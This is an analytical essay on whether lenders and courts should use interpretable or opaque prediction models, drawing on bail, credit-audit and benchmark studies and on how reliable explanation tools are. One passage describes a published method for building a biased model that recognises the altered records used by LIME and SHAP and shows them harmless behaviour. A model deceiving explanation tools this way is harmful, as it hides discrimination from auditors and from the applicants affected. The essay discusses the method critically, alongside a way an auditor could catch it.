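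The researchers then simulated a policy of jailing the defendants the model ranked as highest risk. With the same number of people in jail, failures to appear fell by 24.7 percent and other crime fell by 11.1 percent. The city could instead have jailed about 42 percent fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. When the researchers prevented Black or Hispanic people from making up a larger share of those jailed than of all defendants, failures to appear still fell by 23.0 percent.

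Many of the judges' mistakes involved the riskiest defendants. Judges released about half of those in the top 1 percent of predicted risk, a group that failed to appear 3.6 times as often as defendants in general.

If the estimates are right, thousands of people who could safely have gone home stayed in jail. But the study mainly compares a complex model with judges, and Rudin would ask how that model compares with the best interpretable one. A short score that a defendant could check might have achieved most of the gain. According to the digest, machine learning is transparent because researchers choose the inputs and can find out which matter most. That describes the model in general and would not tell a defendant why he was in jail.

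To calculate the headline figures, the researchers also had to assume that the jailed defendants whom the simulated policy releases would behave like released defendants with similar records. But judges may have seen something in court that the records leave out.

No judge acted on the simulated predictions either, and judges may not use a score as its designers expect. In an experiment described in the bias checklist, judges read about invented defendants, with or without a risk score. The score lowered the probability of incarceration for affluent defendants from 59.5 to 44.4 percent and raised it for relatively poor ones from 45.8 to 61.2 percent. The economist Ashesh Rambachan later studied 758,027 New York decisions. According to the Courthouse News article *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, he found that at least 32 percent of the city's judges made decisions inconsistent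 with the best use of the information they had, but that using an algorithm would not necessarily improve the outcome.

Ludwig and Mullainathan, who co-wrote the bail study, have a professional interest in such tools. They acknowledge that the nonprofit Criminal Justice Agency supported the University of Chicago Crime Lab in building an algorithm for New York City (Ludwig and Mullainathan 2021).

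### Auditing a complex credit model

A regulator may have different goals from a lender, such as narrowing the gap in approvals between ethnic groups. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) ask whether the regulator should then limit the lender to a simple model or allow a complex model and audit it.

In their analysis, the regulator can't read the complex model, so it relies on a linear regression that approximates the model's scores using a few variables. It tells the lender what weight each variable must have in that regression. The lender complies by adjusting only the part of its model that the regression captures. If the regulator instead insists on a simple model, it controls the whole model, but the lender loses whatever predictive power the other variables would have added.

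The audit gives the regulator a better result when:

min E[(f − f_P − β·x)²] < min E[(f_P − β·x)²]

Here f is the model the lender would choose, f_P is the one the regulator would choose, x is the short list of variables, and β is their weights, chosen separately on each side of the formula to minimize the error. E is the average over applicants. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the audit misses, and the right side is the part of the regulator's ideal model that a simple model can't reproduce.

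Suppose the two disagree only about how much weight to give an applicant's average card limit, but a good prediction needs 500 variables. Auditing that one variable removes the whole disagreement. A five-variable model also removes it, but discards most of the information. If the disagreement were spread across hundreds of variables and five of them predicted almost as well as 500, the simple model would be better.

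The audit should therefore concentrate on the source of the disagreement. Many explanation tools are designed to summarize as much of the model's overall behavior as possible, but the few variables in such a summary may cover matters that nobody disputes.

The researchers tested this on about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model was boosted trees with 518 variables, and the simple one was a linear regression with five. The lender approved anyone with at least an 85 percent predicted chance of repaying. Prediction error in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of repayment and the actual outcome, which is 1 if the person repaid and 0 if not.

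| Rule for the lender | Prediction error | Lead of non-minority applicants in approval rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any model, no audit | 0.0934 | 4.55 |
| Five-variable linear model | 0.1103 | 1.79 |
| Any model, general summary | 0.1025 | 0.87 |
| Any model, targeted summary | 0.1031 | 0.04 |

With the targeted audit, the complex model had almost no approval gap and predicted better than the simple model. Without an audit, it had the largest gap. *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, shows in a formal model that for any simple prediction function there is a more complex one that is both more accurate and more equitable. The table suggests that a lender might not choose that function without an audit.

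These results are weaker evidence against Rudin's proposal than they first appear. A linear model using all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, so about 85 percent of the extra error in the five-variable model came from discarding variables and about 15 percent from using a linear model instead of boosted trees. A model with 518 terms is too long for an applicant to follow, but the researchers did not test the kind of additive model that Rudin's group builds, which has a few dozen curves. They did find similar patterns with 10 and 20 variables.

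The audit also serves the regulator rather than the applicant, because it constrains how the model treats people on average but gives a refused applicant no information about her case. A US lender would still have to find the principal reasons for refusing her.

### What institutions would have to do instead of giving reasons

Judging models by their results requires a way to measure those results. London proposes testing a system before release on several datasets that reflect the variety of places where it will be used, to find where it fails. Developers would then compare it with current practice in a trial that measures outcomes patients care about, and keep checking its accuracy afterward. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, claims more generally that people come to trust a model by interacting with it, and that being able to interpret it is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust.

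Judging a lender's model by its results would mean showing that it beats both the old model and the best readable alternative on recent applicants, then tracking defaults and approvals for each group. An audit like the one Blattner and colleagues describe could run before release, when there are no outcomes to examine. They expect fines for bad outcomes to help but not be enough, because outcomes arrive late and a regulator may be unable to tell whether a bad model or a bad economy caused them.

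Penalties paid to the state don't compensate the people harmed, so a system that gives no reasons for individual decisions would also need a way to compensate them. The United States compensates people for some vaccine injuries without requiring them to prove that anyone was at fault, but they still have to show an injury. A person wrongly refused a loan would have to show that she would have repaid it, and the refusal took away her chance to show this by repaying. A lender could pay a small sum to everyone it refused, but most of that money would go to people it had refused correctly.

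A model that gets good results may also have been judged on the wrong measure. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) list this among the recurring flaws of systems that make decisions about people by predicting their futures. Another flaw they list is that good predictions don't always lead to good decisions. For example, a model might correctly predict that a defendant will miss court when a reminder and bus fare would be enough to get him there.

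### A mistake in one person's file

A lender's low error rate doesn't help an applicant whose card balance is recorded incorrectly. She wants to know whether the model is right about her, and an audit of the model's average accuracy will not find her error.

The reply is that giving reasons must prevent more mistakes than the loss of accuracy causes. Suppose 10,000 loan applicants would all repay. A readable model wrongly refuses 800 of them, and an opaque model wrongly refuses 600. In each case, 100 of the refusals result from errors in the applicants' files. Even if all 100 of those people used the readable model's notices to get their refusals corrected, 700 applicants would still be wrongly refused, compared with 600 under the opaque model with no corrections. But if the opaque model wrongly refused 750, again with no corrections, the readable model would leave fewer people wrongly refused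 as long as more than 50 used their notices successfully.

The argument therefore depends on how large the accuracy gap is and how many people overturn an error. It also gives all wrong refusals equal weight. An applicant refused because of a false entry arguably has a stronger complaint than one refused because of an unlucky prediction, since the lender could have corrected the entry if someone had pointed it out, while the prediction error may have been unavoidable.

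### Trials and missing outcomes

London's comparison with medicine depends on someone running the trials. Drug regulators generally require trials before a company can sell a new drug, but US credit law does not require a lender to run one before using a new model to refuse applicants. A lender that stopped giving reasons today would give up that safeguard without having to replace it with trials.

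Trials are possible, though. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* reports a field experiment in hiring for white-collar jobs, in which candidates selected with machine learning were 14 percent more likely to pass their interviews and receive an offer, and were more productive once hired. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues describe a way to evaluate AI recommendations by varying which cases come with one. This method measures how judges or loan officers use a model's advice, which the bail study could not measure.

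Refused applicants are a harder problem. A lender sees which borrowers default, so it learns which approvals were wrong, but it never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. If it refuses everyone with high card use, its records can't show whether that was a mistake. Its monitoring could look excellent for years while it refused thousands of creditworthy people. Blattner and colleagues lacked the same data in a second test, which examined how models would perform in a recession. They had no outcomes for 50,000 rejected applicants, so they assumed that all of them would default in bad times and none in good times.

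The best way to learn whether refused applicants would have repaid is to approve a few at random from below the pass mark. If a lender approved 200 of them and 150 repaid, it would estimate that about 75 percent of the people it refuses would repay, give or take six percentage points. It would lose money on the other 50, so it might reasonably test only applicants near the pass mark. Comparing lenient and strict judges, as the bail study did, costs less, but it requires decision-makers who differ in strictness, and a lender that applies one model to everyone has none.

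### Reasons owed for their own sake

Some people think an institution owes an explanation to anyone it decides against, even if the explanation changes nothing. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* notes that people associate explainable AI with procedural justice and support for democracy, but adds that how this works remains to be seen. The Houston ruling fits this view, because the judge protected the teachers' chance to check their scores without requiring the scores to be reliable.

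The comparison with aspirin is weakest here. A patient usually chooses her treatment and shares her doctor's goal, whereas a loan applicant doesn't choose the lender's model, and the lender profits from decisions that may go against her. She can accept not knowing how a drug works and still reasonably object when a company refuses her a loan and can't say why. London answers that limiting models to tasks on which they have proved accurate protects people from arbitrary power. That limit does protect them from careless institutions, but it doesn't give an individual any grounds she can dispute.

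Those who would judge models by their results can reply that requiring reasons harms people other than those who demand them. If a readable model refuses 200 more creditworthy applicants than an opaque one, those 200 receive a truthful explanation instead of a loan, and most would presumably prefer the loan. Someone who believes that reasons are owed regardless can accept these extra refusals, but should be able to say how many would outweigh the duty to give reasons.

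## How much accuracy interpretable models give up

How many more people a readable model would wrongly refuse depends partly on how much less accurate it is than an opaque one, and that gap varies with the data. On public credit datasets, the best additive models trail the best opaque ones by 0.002 to 0.009 in AUC. On tabular data about other subjects, the gap is often wider, and it has probably grown since 2019. The gap is hardest to measure for text, images and transaction histories, where a readable model also needs inputs that people can name.

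### Sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is probably the largest comparison of interpretable models so far. It uses 216 datasets, 137 for predicting a quantity and 79 for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The researchers count nine methods for quantities and seven for yes-or-no outcomes, with four in both lists. The methods include linear and logistic regression, decision trees, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula. On each dataset, they trained every method on half the cases, chose its settings on a quarter, and tested it on the rest. They repeated this four times with different splits.

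The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), an additive model like the one Caruana's team built for pneumonia, did best. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) explain in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* that the EBM uses small decision trees to improve one factor's curve at a time, cycling through the factors many times. It then averages the curves from several copies trained on different samples of the data.

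The EBM ranked clearly first at predicting quantities, followed by symbolic regression, an additive model built from neural networks, and a linear model with squared and combined terms. On yes-or-no tasks, which are closer to decisions about loans or bail, the EBM led only slightly, a simple method called naive Bayes did badly, and the other models' results overlapped. Sparse trees had far fewer branches than ordinary decision trees and did about as well, but they took roughly 100 times as long to train.

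Billa and colleagues also tested the models under changed conditions. When the models predicted quantities, the researchers trained each one without one quarter of the range of outcomes and tested it on that quarter, as if a model trained on cheaper houses had to price the most expensive ones. The EBM, symbolic regression and the neural additive model still ranked highest, while decision trees and the model with squared terms fell in the rankings. When the models predicted yes-or-no outcomes, the researchers changed the share of positive cases in the test, at most halving or doubling it, and the rankings still overlapped. A recession could double a lender's default rate, but it would also change which borrowers default, and this test did not simulate that.

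The researchers then tried to predict from a dataset's characteristics, such as its size and number of inputs, which method would do best. This worked when the methods were predicting quantities, but not yes-or-no outcomes. A lender therefore can't tell in advance which interpretable method will suit its data. If it tries only one, it may underestimate how accurate interpretable models are, which would weaken the reporting rule Rudin proposed.

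### Boosted trees and pretrained models

Billa and colleagues included no opaque models, so their results rank interpretable methods but do not measure the accuracy gap. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared an EBM with opaque models on 51 datasets, picked by hand from 1,053. The researchers tried about 200 settings for most models and rated the results with Elo, a chess system in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated one wins. The EBM scored 1292, LightGBM, the best of the boosted-tree programs, scored 1532, and the best neural network scored 1569. At those ratings, LightGBM should beat the EBM about 80 percent of the time.

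Elo ratings don't reflect the size of a win, and the EBM's losses ranged from tiny to large. It trailed the best model by 0.004 in AUC at predicting diabetes. Its typical error was 45 percent larger than the best model's at predicting a physical property of proteins, and 80 percent larger at predicting the sound an aircraft wing makes. This fits Rudin's view that complex models gain little when outcomes depend partly on chance. But the EBM also trailed by 0.045 in AUC at predicting whether drivers would accept a coupon, which surely involves some chance. Boosted trees did nearly as well there as the best neural network, so the EBM probably trailed because several factors acted together in ways that its single-factor curves and pairwise terms could not capture.

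The strongest opaque models for tables are now neural networks pretrained on a large number of other tables, often artificial ones. A lender gives the network its records of past borrowers, with their outcomes, and a new application, and the network outputs a prediction without further training. That prediction depends on the past borrowers' records as well as the applicant's own, so it is even harder to trace than the output of boosted trees.

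In mid-2025 these models led mainly on small tables. *TabPFN-3*, a May 2026 report on one of them, rated that model's strongest version more than 200 Elo points above every model outside its family. By September 2026, Jäger, Erickson and colleagues reported in *TabPFN-3.5* that the strongest version of its successor beat the best model that was not pretrained in 96 percent of tests on the TabArena datasets. Prior Labs, which makes both models, says the new one can handle a million rows and 6,000 inputs.

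The lead is smaller under conditions that resemble lending. Lenders use the records of past applicants to predict how future ones will behave, and a large lender may have millions of records. Jäger and colleagues found that carefully tuned neural networks still did better on large tables and on tests that used earlier cases to predict later ones. When the researchers left out tables with more than 100,000 rows, their model did as well as the neural networks at predicting later cases.

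The TabPFN-3.5 comparisons include no interpretable model. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, October 2026) compares an EBM with TabICLv2, a pretrained model like TabPFN-3.5, and CatBoost, a boosted-tree program. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on four collections of datasets.

| Collection | Datasets | Logistic regression | EBM | CatBoost | TabICLv2 |
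|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 76.4 | 84.0 | 84.9 | 87.2 |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 80.6 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| TALENT | 181 | 73.8 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 83.0 |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 78.0 | 82.5 | 82.4 | 83.9 |

The EBM was within a percentage point of CatBoost on three of the four collections, but it trailed the pretrained model by 1.4 to 5.1 points. When Rudin wrote her essay in 2019, boosted trees were the opaque models usually used for comparison on tabular data. Additive models could often match them and often still can, but boosted trees are no longer the best opaque models. The accuracy gap on tabular data in general has therefore very probably widened since then, although nobody has run the same comparison at both dates.

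### Credit files

The gap on credit data was small in 2025. The table shows the AUCs that Erickson and colleagues obtained on four public credit datasets and one on Polish company bankruptcies.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | EBM | Best boosted trees | Best of all models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.002 |
| Home equity credit lines | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.801 | 0.002 |
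| Credit card clients | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.004 |
| German credit | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.796 | 0.009 |
| Polish bankruptcies | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.981 | 0.017 |

On the four credit datasets, the gap is no larger than the typical variation between test samples. On the three larger ones, the EBM achieved about nine-tenths of the best model's improvement over logistic regression. Studies that use logistic regression to represent all interpretable models can therefore exaggerate the gap several times over.

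The EBM scores in the table come from blends of several EBMs with different settings, which would be harder to read than a single EBM. Using only the best settings lowered the AUC by 0.005 on the German data and by at most 0.001 on the other credit datasets.

The home equity data is from FICO's 2018 challenge. The best additive model from Rudin's team scored slightly higher than boosting on it, while seven years later the best opaque model led the EBM by 0.002. The two studies split the data differently, so this is at most a faint sign of a widening gap. The change is much clearer on the Polish data, where Jäger and colleagues report an AUC above 0.997. The gap would be at least 0.033 if the EBM still scored 0.964. Bankruptcy presumably depends partly on luck, so a score that high may partly reflect a quirk of the dataset.

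Real lending data would be better evidence than these public files. The German dataset dates from 1994 and has only 1,000 applicants. The FinRegLab and Stanford study used real credit bureau records, but it found its gap of 0.05 between boosted trees and logistic regression and did not test an additive model. If an EBM closed nine-tenths of that gap, as it did on the larger public datasets, about 0.005 would remain. This is only a guess, because the bureau data had 652 inputs while the home equity data has 23, and more inputs leave more room for complicated interactions.

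### From AUC to wrong refusals

In lending, a gap of 0.017, as in the 2025 Polish results or Selbæk and Hammer's study, would mean 17 more correct rankings in every 1,000 pairs of a defaulter and a borrower who repaid. Most of those changes would not affect who gets a loan, because they would not move either person across the pass mark.

Suppose six people apply for a loan. Two of them would default (D) and four would repay (R). Two models rank them from riskiest to safest:

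| Model | Ranking | AUC | Wrong refusals if the lender refuses one | Wrong refusals if the lender refuses three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | D R R D R R | 0.75 | 0 | 2 |
| B | R D D R R R | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

Both models rank the defaulter as riskier in six of the eight pairs, so their AUCs are equal. But model B would work better for a lender that refuses half of all applicants, and model A for one that refuses only the riskiest applicant.

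A model with a slightly higher AUC can still make more mistakes. When Liyanage and Thayasivam tuned an EBM that detects fraudulent card payments, its average AUC rose from 0.9828 to 0.9832. But on a test set with 123 frauds, the tuned model caught 93 instead of 97 and raised 13 false alarms instead of 10. To find out how much worse its decisions would be with a readable model, a lender has to set a pass mark for each model and count the people who repaid but would have fallen below it.

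### Text, images and transaction histories

An applicant can check a card balance, but an opaque model may also use an employer's letter, a photograph of a house or two years of bank transactions. These have to become numbers before any model can use them, and the usual conversion makes it hard to say what each number represents.

Jäger and colleagues tested their model on 40 datasets that combine ordinary columns with free text or images. For models that cannot process text or images directly, the standard method is to have another neural network turn each item into a long list of numbers, then compress the list to 30. An EBM could use those 30 numbers and produce a clear curve for each. But if a lender truthfully told an applicant that component 12 of her letter was too low, she could not check or dispute it.

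The TabPFN-3.5 family ranked first on these datasets and on 21 tasks that use linked tables, such as a bank might keep for its customers and their payments. The comparisons did not include an EBM or any similar model, so they show which opaque models do best on this kind of data but not how much accuracy interpretable models give up.

An interpretable model can give up no accuracy and still base its decisions on grounds that outsiders can't understand. Liyanage and Thayasivam cite results from the EBM software's documentation in which the EBM and XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, both have an AUC of 0.981 at detecting fraud in European card transactions. But the dataset's inputs are anonymous, so although anyone can follow the EBM's arithmetic, nobody outside the organization that prepared the data can say what most of its curves represent.

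A lender can avoid this problem by first calculating named summaries, such as monthly income or the number of overdrafts. A widely used spam dataset does this for email, describing each message by 57 figures that include the frequency of certain words and exclamation marks and the longest run of capital letters. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, report results on it using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. XGBoost scored 0.957 and logistic regression 0.921. Because every model had only the 57 figures, the comparison can't show how much accuracy was lost by discarding the rest of the message. A lender that reduced two years of payments to a few summaries would face the same uncertainty.

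### Attempts to close the gap

Some researchers are trying to make the new models themselves readable. Elhadri and colleagues use a second neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the internal signals of an ordinary one into features that are each supposed to represent one thing. The final prediction is a weighted sum of these features. A separate program then generates a short rule describing the cases that activate each feature most strongly, such as "unmarried, under 38 and below a certain level of education".

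On the German credit data, this model had an F1 of 0.700, compared with 0.716 for XGBoost and 0.701 for logistic regression. A typical decision used 19 features, each with a rule of about three conditions, so an applicant would have to read nearly 60 conditions to follow a model no more accurate than logistic regression. The results were better on some other datasets, including one on bank customers who leave, where the model matched XGBoost. But the rules are themselves post-hoc explanations. They describe only some of the cases that activate a feature, and the model still uses features for which the program can't find a rule.

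The method that Eisenberg and colleagues published in October 2026, called TICL³, loses little accuracy. It uses the pretrained model TabICLv2 to build a new linear formula for each person. First, the program fits one linear formula to the pretrained model's predictions for all the training cases. When a new applicant arrives, it uses the pretrained model's internal representation of her record to find up to 400 similar past cases. It fits a second linear formula to the errors that the shared formula makes on those cases, giving more weight to the most similar ones. Adding the two formulas together gives her score:

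score = baseline + Σ wⱼ (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ)

Here xⱼ is her value for factor j, x̄ⱼ is the average value in the training data, and wⱼ is the sum of the factor's weights in the two formulas. Each term is one factor's contribution to her score. The contributions add up exactly to the difference between her score and the baseline because they are calculated from the same formula that produces the score.

On the four collections in the earlier table, TICL³ trailed the pretrained model by 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points and beat the EBM by 0.8 to 3.8 points. It also beat CatBoost in 266 of 386 comparisons.

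Nobody can follow how the pretrained model represents an applicant's record, why that representation makes certain past cases count as similar, or how the facts about her influenced the weights in her formula. These unreadable parts account for much of the accuracy. On ten datasets, the shared formula alone was right 76 percent of the time, and adding the correction based on similar cases raised this to 90 percent.

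This matters when an applicant contests a decision. Correcting a card balance in an EBM changes only the terms that use the balance. With TICL³, the corrected record may resemble different past borrowers, in which case the program would fit new weights and every contribution could change. Even a factor with zero weight may have affected the result by influencing which cases counted as similar. The lender can still rerun the process on the corrected record, as it could with any opaque model, but the applicant can't predict the outcome from the formula she was given.

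A faster version of the method uses formulas prepared in advance. In 44 percent of the real cases tested, it gave every factor a contribution of zero, which left the decision unexplained. Eisenberg and colleagues therefore do not recommend it as an equally good way to explain decisions.

### What distorts these comparisons

Researchers can make a competing model look worse by giving it poor settings. The study that introduced the neural additive model reported that the model could beat the EBM, but Billa and colleagues found that the study had not allowed the EBM any terms for pairs of factors. With those terms, the EBM usually did better. The method of choosing settings also affects the rankings. When Erickson and colleagues chose each model's settings using one held-out sample instead of eight rotating ones, every model looked worse than it could be, and models that already averaged many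 smaller models gained an unfair advantage.

The people running these tests often have a stake in the result. Prior Labs sells access to its models, and the TabArena study ranked models that several of its own authors had developed. Eisenberg and colleagues limited every model to 1,600 training cases, which probably helped the pretrained models, since their advantage has been greatest on small datasets. A lender with a million past borrowers might see a smaller gap.

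Mistakes in the recorded outcomes can shrink the measured gap or create a false one. Suppose a tenth of the borrowers recorded as defaulters had repaid, and that these errors were random. No model could distinguish those borrowers from the others who repaid, so any model would rank a tenth of the pairs correctly only half the time, on average. A true gap of 0.020 would then appear as 0.018. Errors with a pattern are more dangerous because a complex model might learn the pattern. If a lender's old software wrongly recorded defaults for customers who paid by check on a holiday, the model could gain accuracy on the test by predicting the software's mistakes.

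Credit datasets also generally leave out refused applicants. If the old scorecard refused everyone using more than 90 percent of their credit, the measured accuracy gap does not cover those applicants, and the gap among all applicants could be larger or smaller. Both an EBM and an opaque model would have to extrapolate to the missing group. With the EBM, the lender could at least look at the curve for credit use above 90 percent and see how it affects their scores.

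## Whether reasons produced after the decision are true

A lender that uses an opaque model for its extra accuracy must still give refused applicants reasons, and it has to produce them by some other means. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes unsound explanations, which cite a factor that did not influence the result, from incomplete ones, which omit a factor that did. An unsound explanation sends the applicant to check a record that played no part in the refusal, while an incomplete one may send her to a real problem but leave an incorrect entry unnoticed.

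### Different tools, different reasons

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation tools at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist recalled a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted against the applicant in one method's explanation and in the applicant's favor in another's.

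The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on data that included COMPAS records and the German credit applications. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which had only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in partly reversed order. Disagreement was generally greater on the credit data, which has 20 features. It was at least as great for neural networks as for logistic regression.

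The explanation methods LIME and SHAP can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. LIME estimates how the score responds to small changes in the applicant's record, while SHAP divides up the difference between her score and an average score. Suppose a linear model penalizes card use, and an applicant's card use is exactly average. SHAP gives card use a value of zero, since it does not set her apart from other people. LIME gives it a large weight, since using less credit would raise her score. The lender can choose the method whose result it prefers, and the applicant cannot tell from a refusal notice which one it used.

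Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or did not know how to choose.

Agreement between explanation tools does not prove that they are right. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can control when they train a model. If a lender trains its model so that two tools agree, their agreement is no longer independent evidence that either is right.

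### Models built to mislead the tools

A dishonest lender could even build a biased model for which LIME and SHAP report harmless reasons, using a method that Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) demonstrated in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. Both tools run the model on altered records, many of which look unlike any real application. A model that can distinguish altered records from real applications can discriminate only on the real ones.

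This attack requires a developer who sets out to deceive, so it does not show that the tools mislead honest lenders. But Congress wanted refusal notices to deter discrimination, and a lender that discriminates on purpose has a motive to hide it. An auditor could still catch the lender by comparing its decisions on real applications, because those would look fair only if the model approved the people it would otherwise discriminate against.

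### What a Shapley value leaves open

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that applies to honest lenders too. It covers SHAP and any other method whose values have two properties. The values add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the comparison group's average score, and when factors do not interact, each factor's value is the same as if the method had considered that factor alone.

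A model with a single factor is enough to show the problem. Suppose a lender compares a refused applicant, who uses 60 percent of her available credit, with an approved one who uses 20 percent. Two possible models give these scores:

| Card use | 20% (approved applicant) | 50% | 60% (refused applicant) | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 205 | 175 | 165 | 155 |
| Model B | 205 | 155 | 165 | 175 |

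Card use is the only factor, so in both models its Shapley value is the whole difference between the two applicants' scores, −40. If the refused applicant proves that her true card use is 50 percent, her score rises by 10 points under model A and falls by 10 under model B. Model B would be a strange way to score loans, but the value of −40 does not rule it out.

The theorem generalizes this example. Suppose someone uses only the Shapley values to answer a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near an applicant's record, such as whether slightly lower card use would raise her score. Then:

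specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of answering yes when the truth is yes, and specificity is the chance of answering no when the truth is no. Each is calculated for the possible model that makes it lowest. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, so using the values is not guaranteed to be better than guessing. The proof works by keeping the model's behavior near the applicant fixed and changing it elsewhere to make the value equal any chosen number.

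That result depends on two main assumptions. The model must belong to a family flexible enough to bend in this way, such as neural networks, and the comparison group must include people outside that range. Boosted trees produce steps instead of slopes, so they do not strictly meet the first condition, although a set of trees could produce either row of the table. The theorem also describes the worst case, and models trained on real data might behave better.

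Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them on credit approvals. They then used explanation methods to predict whether raising or lowering a factor would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the factor at all. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables of data.

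The FinRegLab and Stanford study found the opposite ranking, with SHAP far ahead of LIME on credit models. The two results are compatible because the tests differed. The credit study looked for the inputs most closely tied to a refusal, which is similar to what SHAP measures, while Bilodeau's team examined the effects of modest changes to one factor at a time.

These values can therefore still be used for their most common purpose in lending, which is to name factors in a notice. Under both models in the table, card use lowered the applicant's score compared with the approved applicant's, so a notice naming card use would be accurate. But an employee could not use the −40 to predict how a smaller correction would change the score. A value of zero also does not prove that the model ignores a factor, so a lender could not use a zero to show that an applicant's neighborhood made no difference.

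Attribution methods remain reliable for linear models, and a model's slope at the applicant's record correctly describes the effect of a small enough change. For other questions, the researchers recommend running the model repeatedly. In one example with ten factors, provided the model's output could not change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 percent of the cases in which the model was sensitive to a small change, with no false alarms. A lender checking the effect of one disputed balance needs only one run.

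*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that explanations that assign a value to each feature can fail when a group of features is correlated, even on very simple functions. It also shows that assigning values to groups of features can help. But if a lender groups balance, credit limit and card use, the notice might not tell the applicant which of the three to check.

### Whether an accurate explanation can reveal a wrong decision

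Freiesleben and colleagues argue that even an accurate explanation will rarely show that the decision was wrong. In one of their examples, LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chances. She finds this absurd and may be right, but her objection proves only that the model is wrong about some application similar to hers. Its estimate for the loan she requested could still be correct.

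They prove similar results for two other kinds of explanation. A counterfactual may show that someone almost identical to the applicant would have been approved, which seems inconsistent. An anchor, a set of facts that nearly always produces the same result for similar people, may conflict with what she considers a good reason for approval. In either case, she can show at most that the model gets some similar case wrong. Almost every model makes some mistakes, so the lender could concede this and still refuse her. The results also assume that her intuition is sound. A lender may have good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently even if everything else about them matches.

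Disagreement among equally good models is stronger evidence. Developers can create a pool of such models by retraining with different arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. If the applicant's file is correct, the chance that a model drawn from this pool is wrong about her is at least:

min(share of models that approve her, share that refuse her)

If 70 of 100 such models refuse her and 30 approve her, the chance that the decision is wrong is at least 30 percent. A decision is wrong here if it differs from the one the lender would make knowing the true probability that people with her record repay. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend telling people this figure and argue that EU data protection law already gives them some rights to such evidence.

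Other papers from 2026 also question whether the usual explanations are enough. Huang and Grote find counterfactuals inefficient for detecting errors in data or computation, and propose letting people choose a limited number of changes to test on the model. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that existing methods are inadequate for credit scoring and that EU law needs a broader notion of explanation. It favors "justifiable AI", which would supply the legal rationale or supporting evidence for a decision. That might help a court decide whether a refusal was acceptable, but a lender could write a good justification for a decision it had made on other grounds.

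### Language models that explain another system's decision

Institutions can now use a language model to turn a score or set of rules into a readable letter. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes an example that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about an applicant in the German credit data. The letter lists the applicant's risk as 70 percent against a limit of 25 percent, gives the length of the loan as the main reason, and recommends a loan closer to 18 months.

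The study rates this letter fully faithful because it gives the correct predicted risk and matches the size, direction and order of the SHAP values. This confirms only that Claude copied the explanation correctly, not that the SHAP values answer the applicant's question. Bilodeau's theorem means the values cannot guarantee that a shorter loan would help. A lender could check the advice by running its scoring model with a term of 18 months.

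*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) examines decisions made by written rules, so the true reasons are known exactly. The rules came from four software access systems and three US benefit programs, covering food assistance, public housing and student aid. Twenty language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, received the rules, a request and its denial, and had to explain the denial.

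In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and also owned a suitable home, either of which disqualified it. A small model, Gemma-4-12B, gave only the assets as the reason. That reason was true, but if the family had proved the asset figure wrong, the agency would still have refused it because of the home.

Of 17,859 explanations that fully stated at least one true reason for a denial that had several, 37 percent named nothing the person could change to reverse the denial. Checking whether the stated reasons were correct identified these explanations no better than chance (AUC 0.49). Strong language models did identify them when asked whether acting on the explanation would reverse the denial.

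The newest models did much better. The five from Anthropic and OpenAI gave enough information for a reversal in 92 to 99 percent of denials with several reasons. The problem remained for denials with at least four independent reasons, where six of nine sets of results from the leading models and from open models using extended reasoning fell below 80 percent. Asking for every applicable rule improved the results of every open model that had room to improve, so an agency could reduce the problem by changing its instructions. It could avoid the problem by taking the reasons directly from the rules and using the language model only to word them.

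### Language models that explain their own decisions

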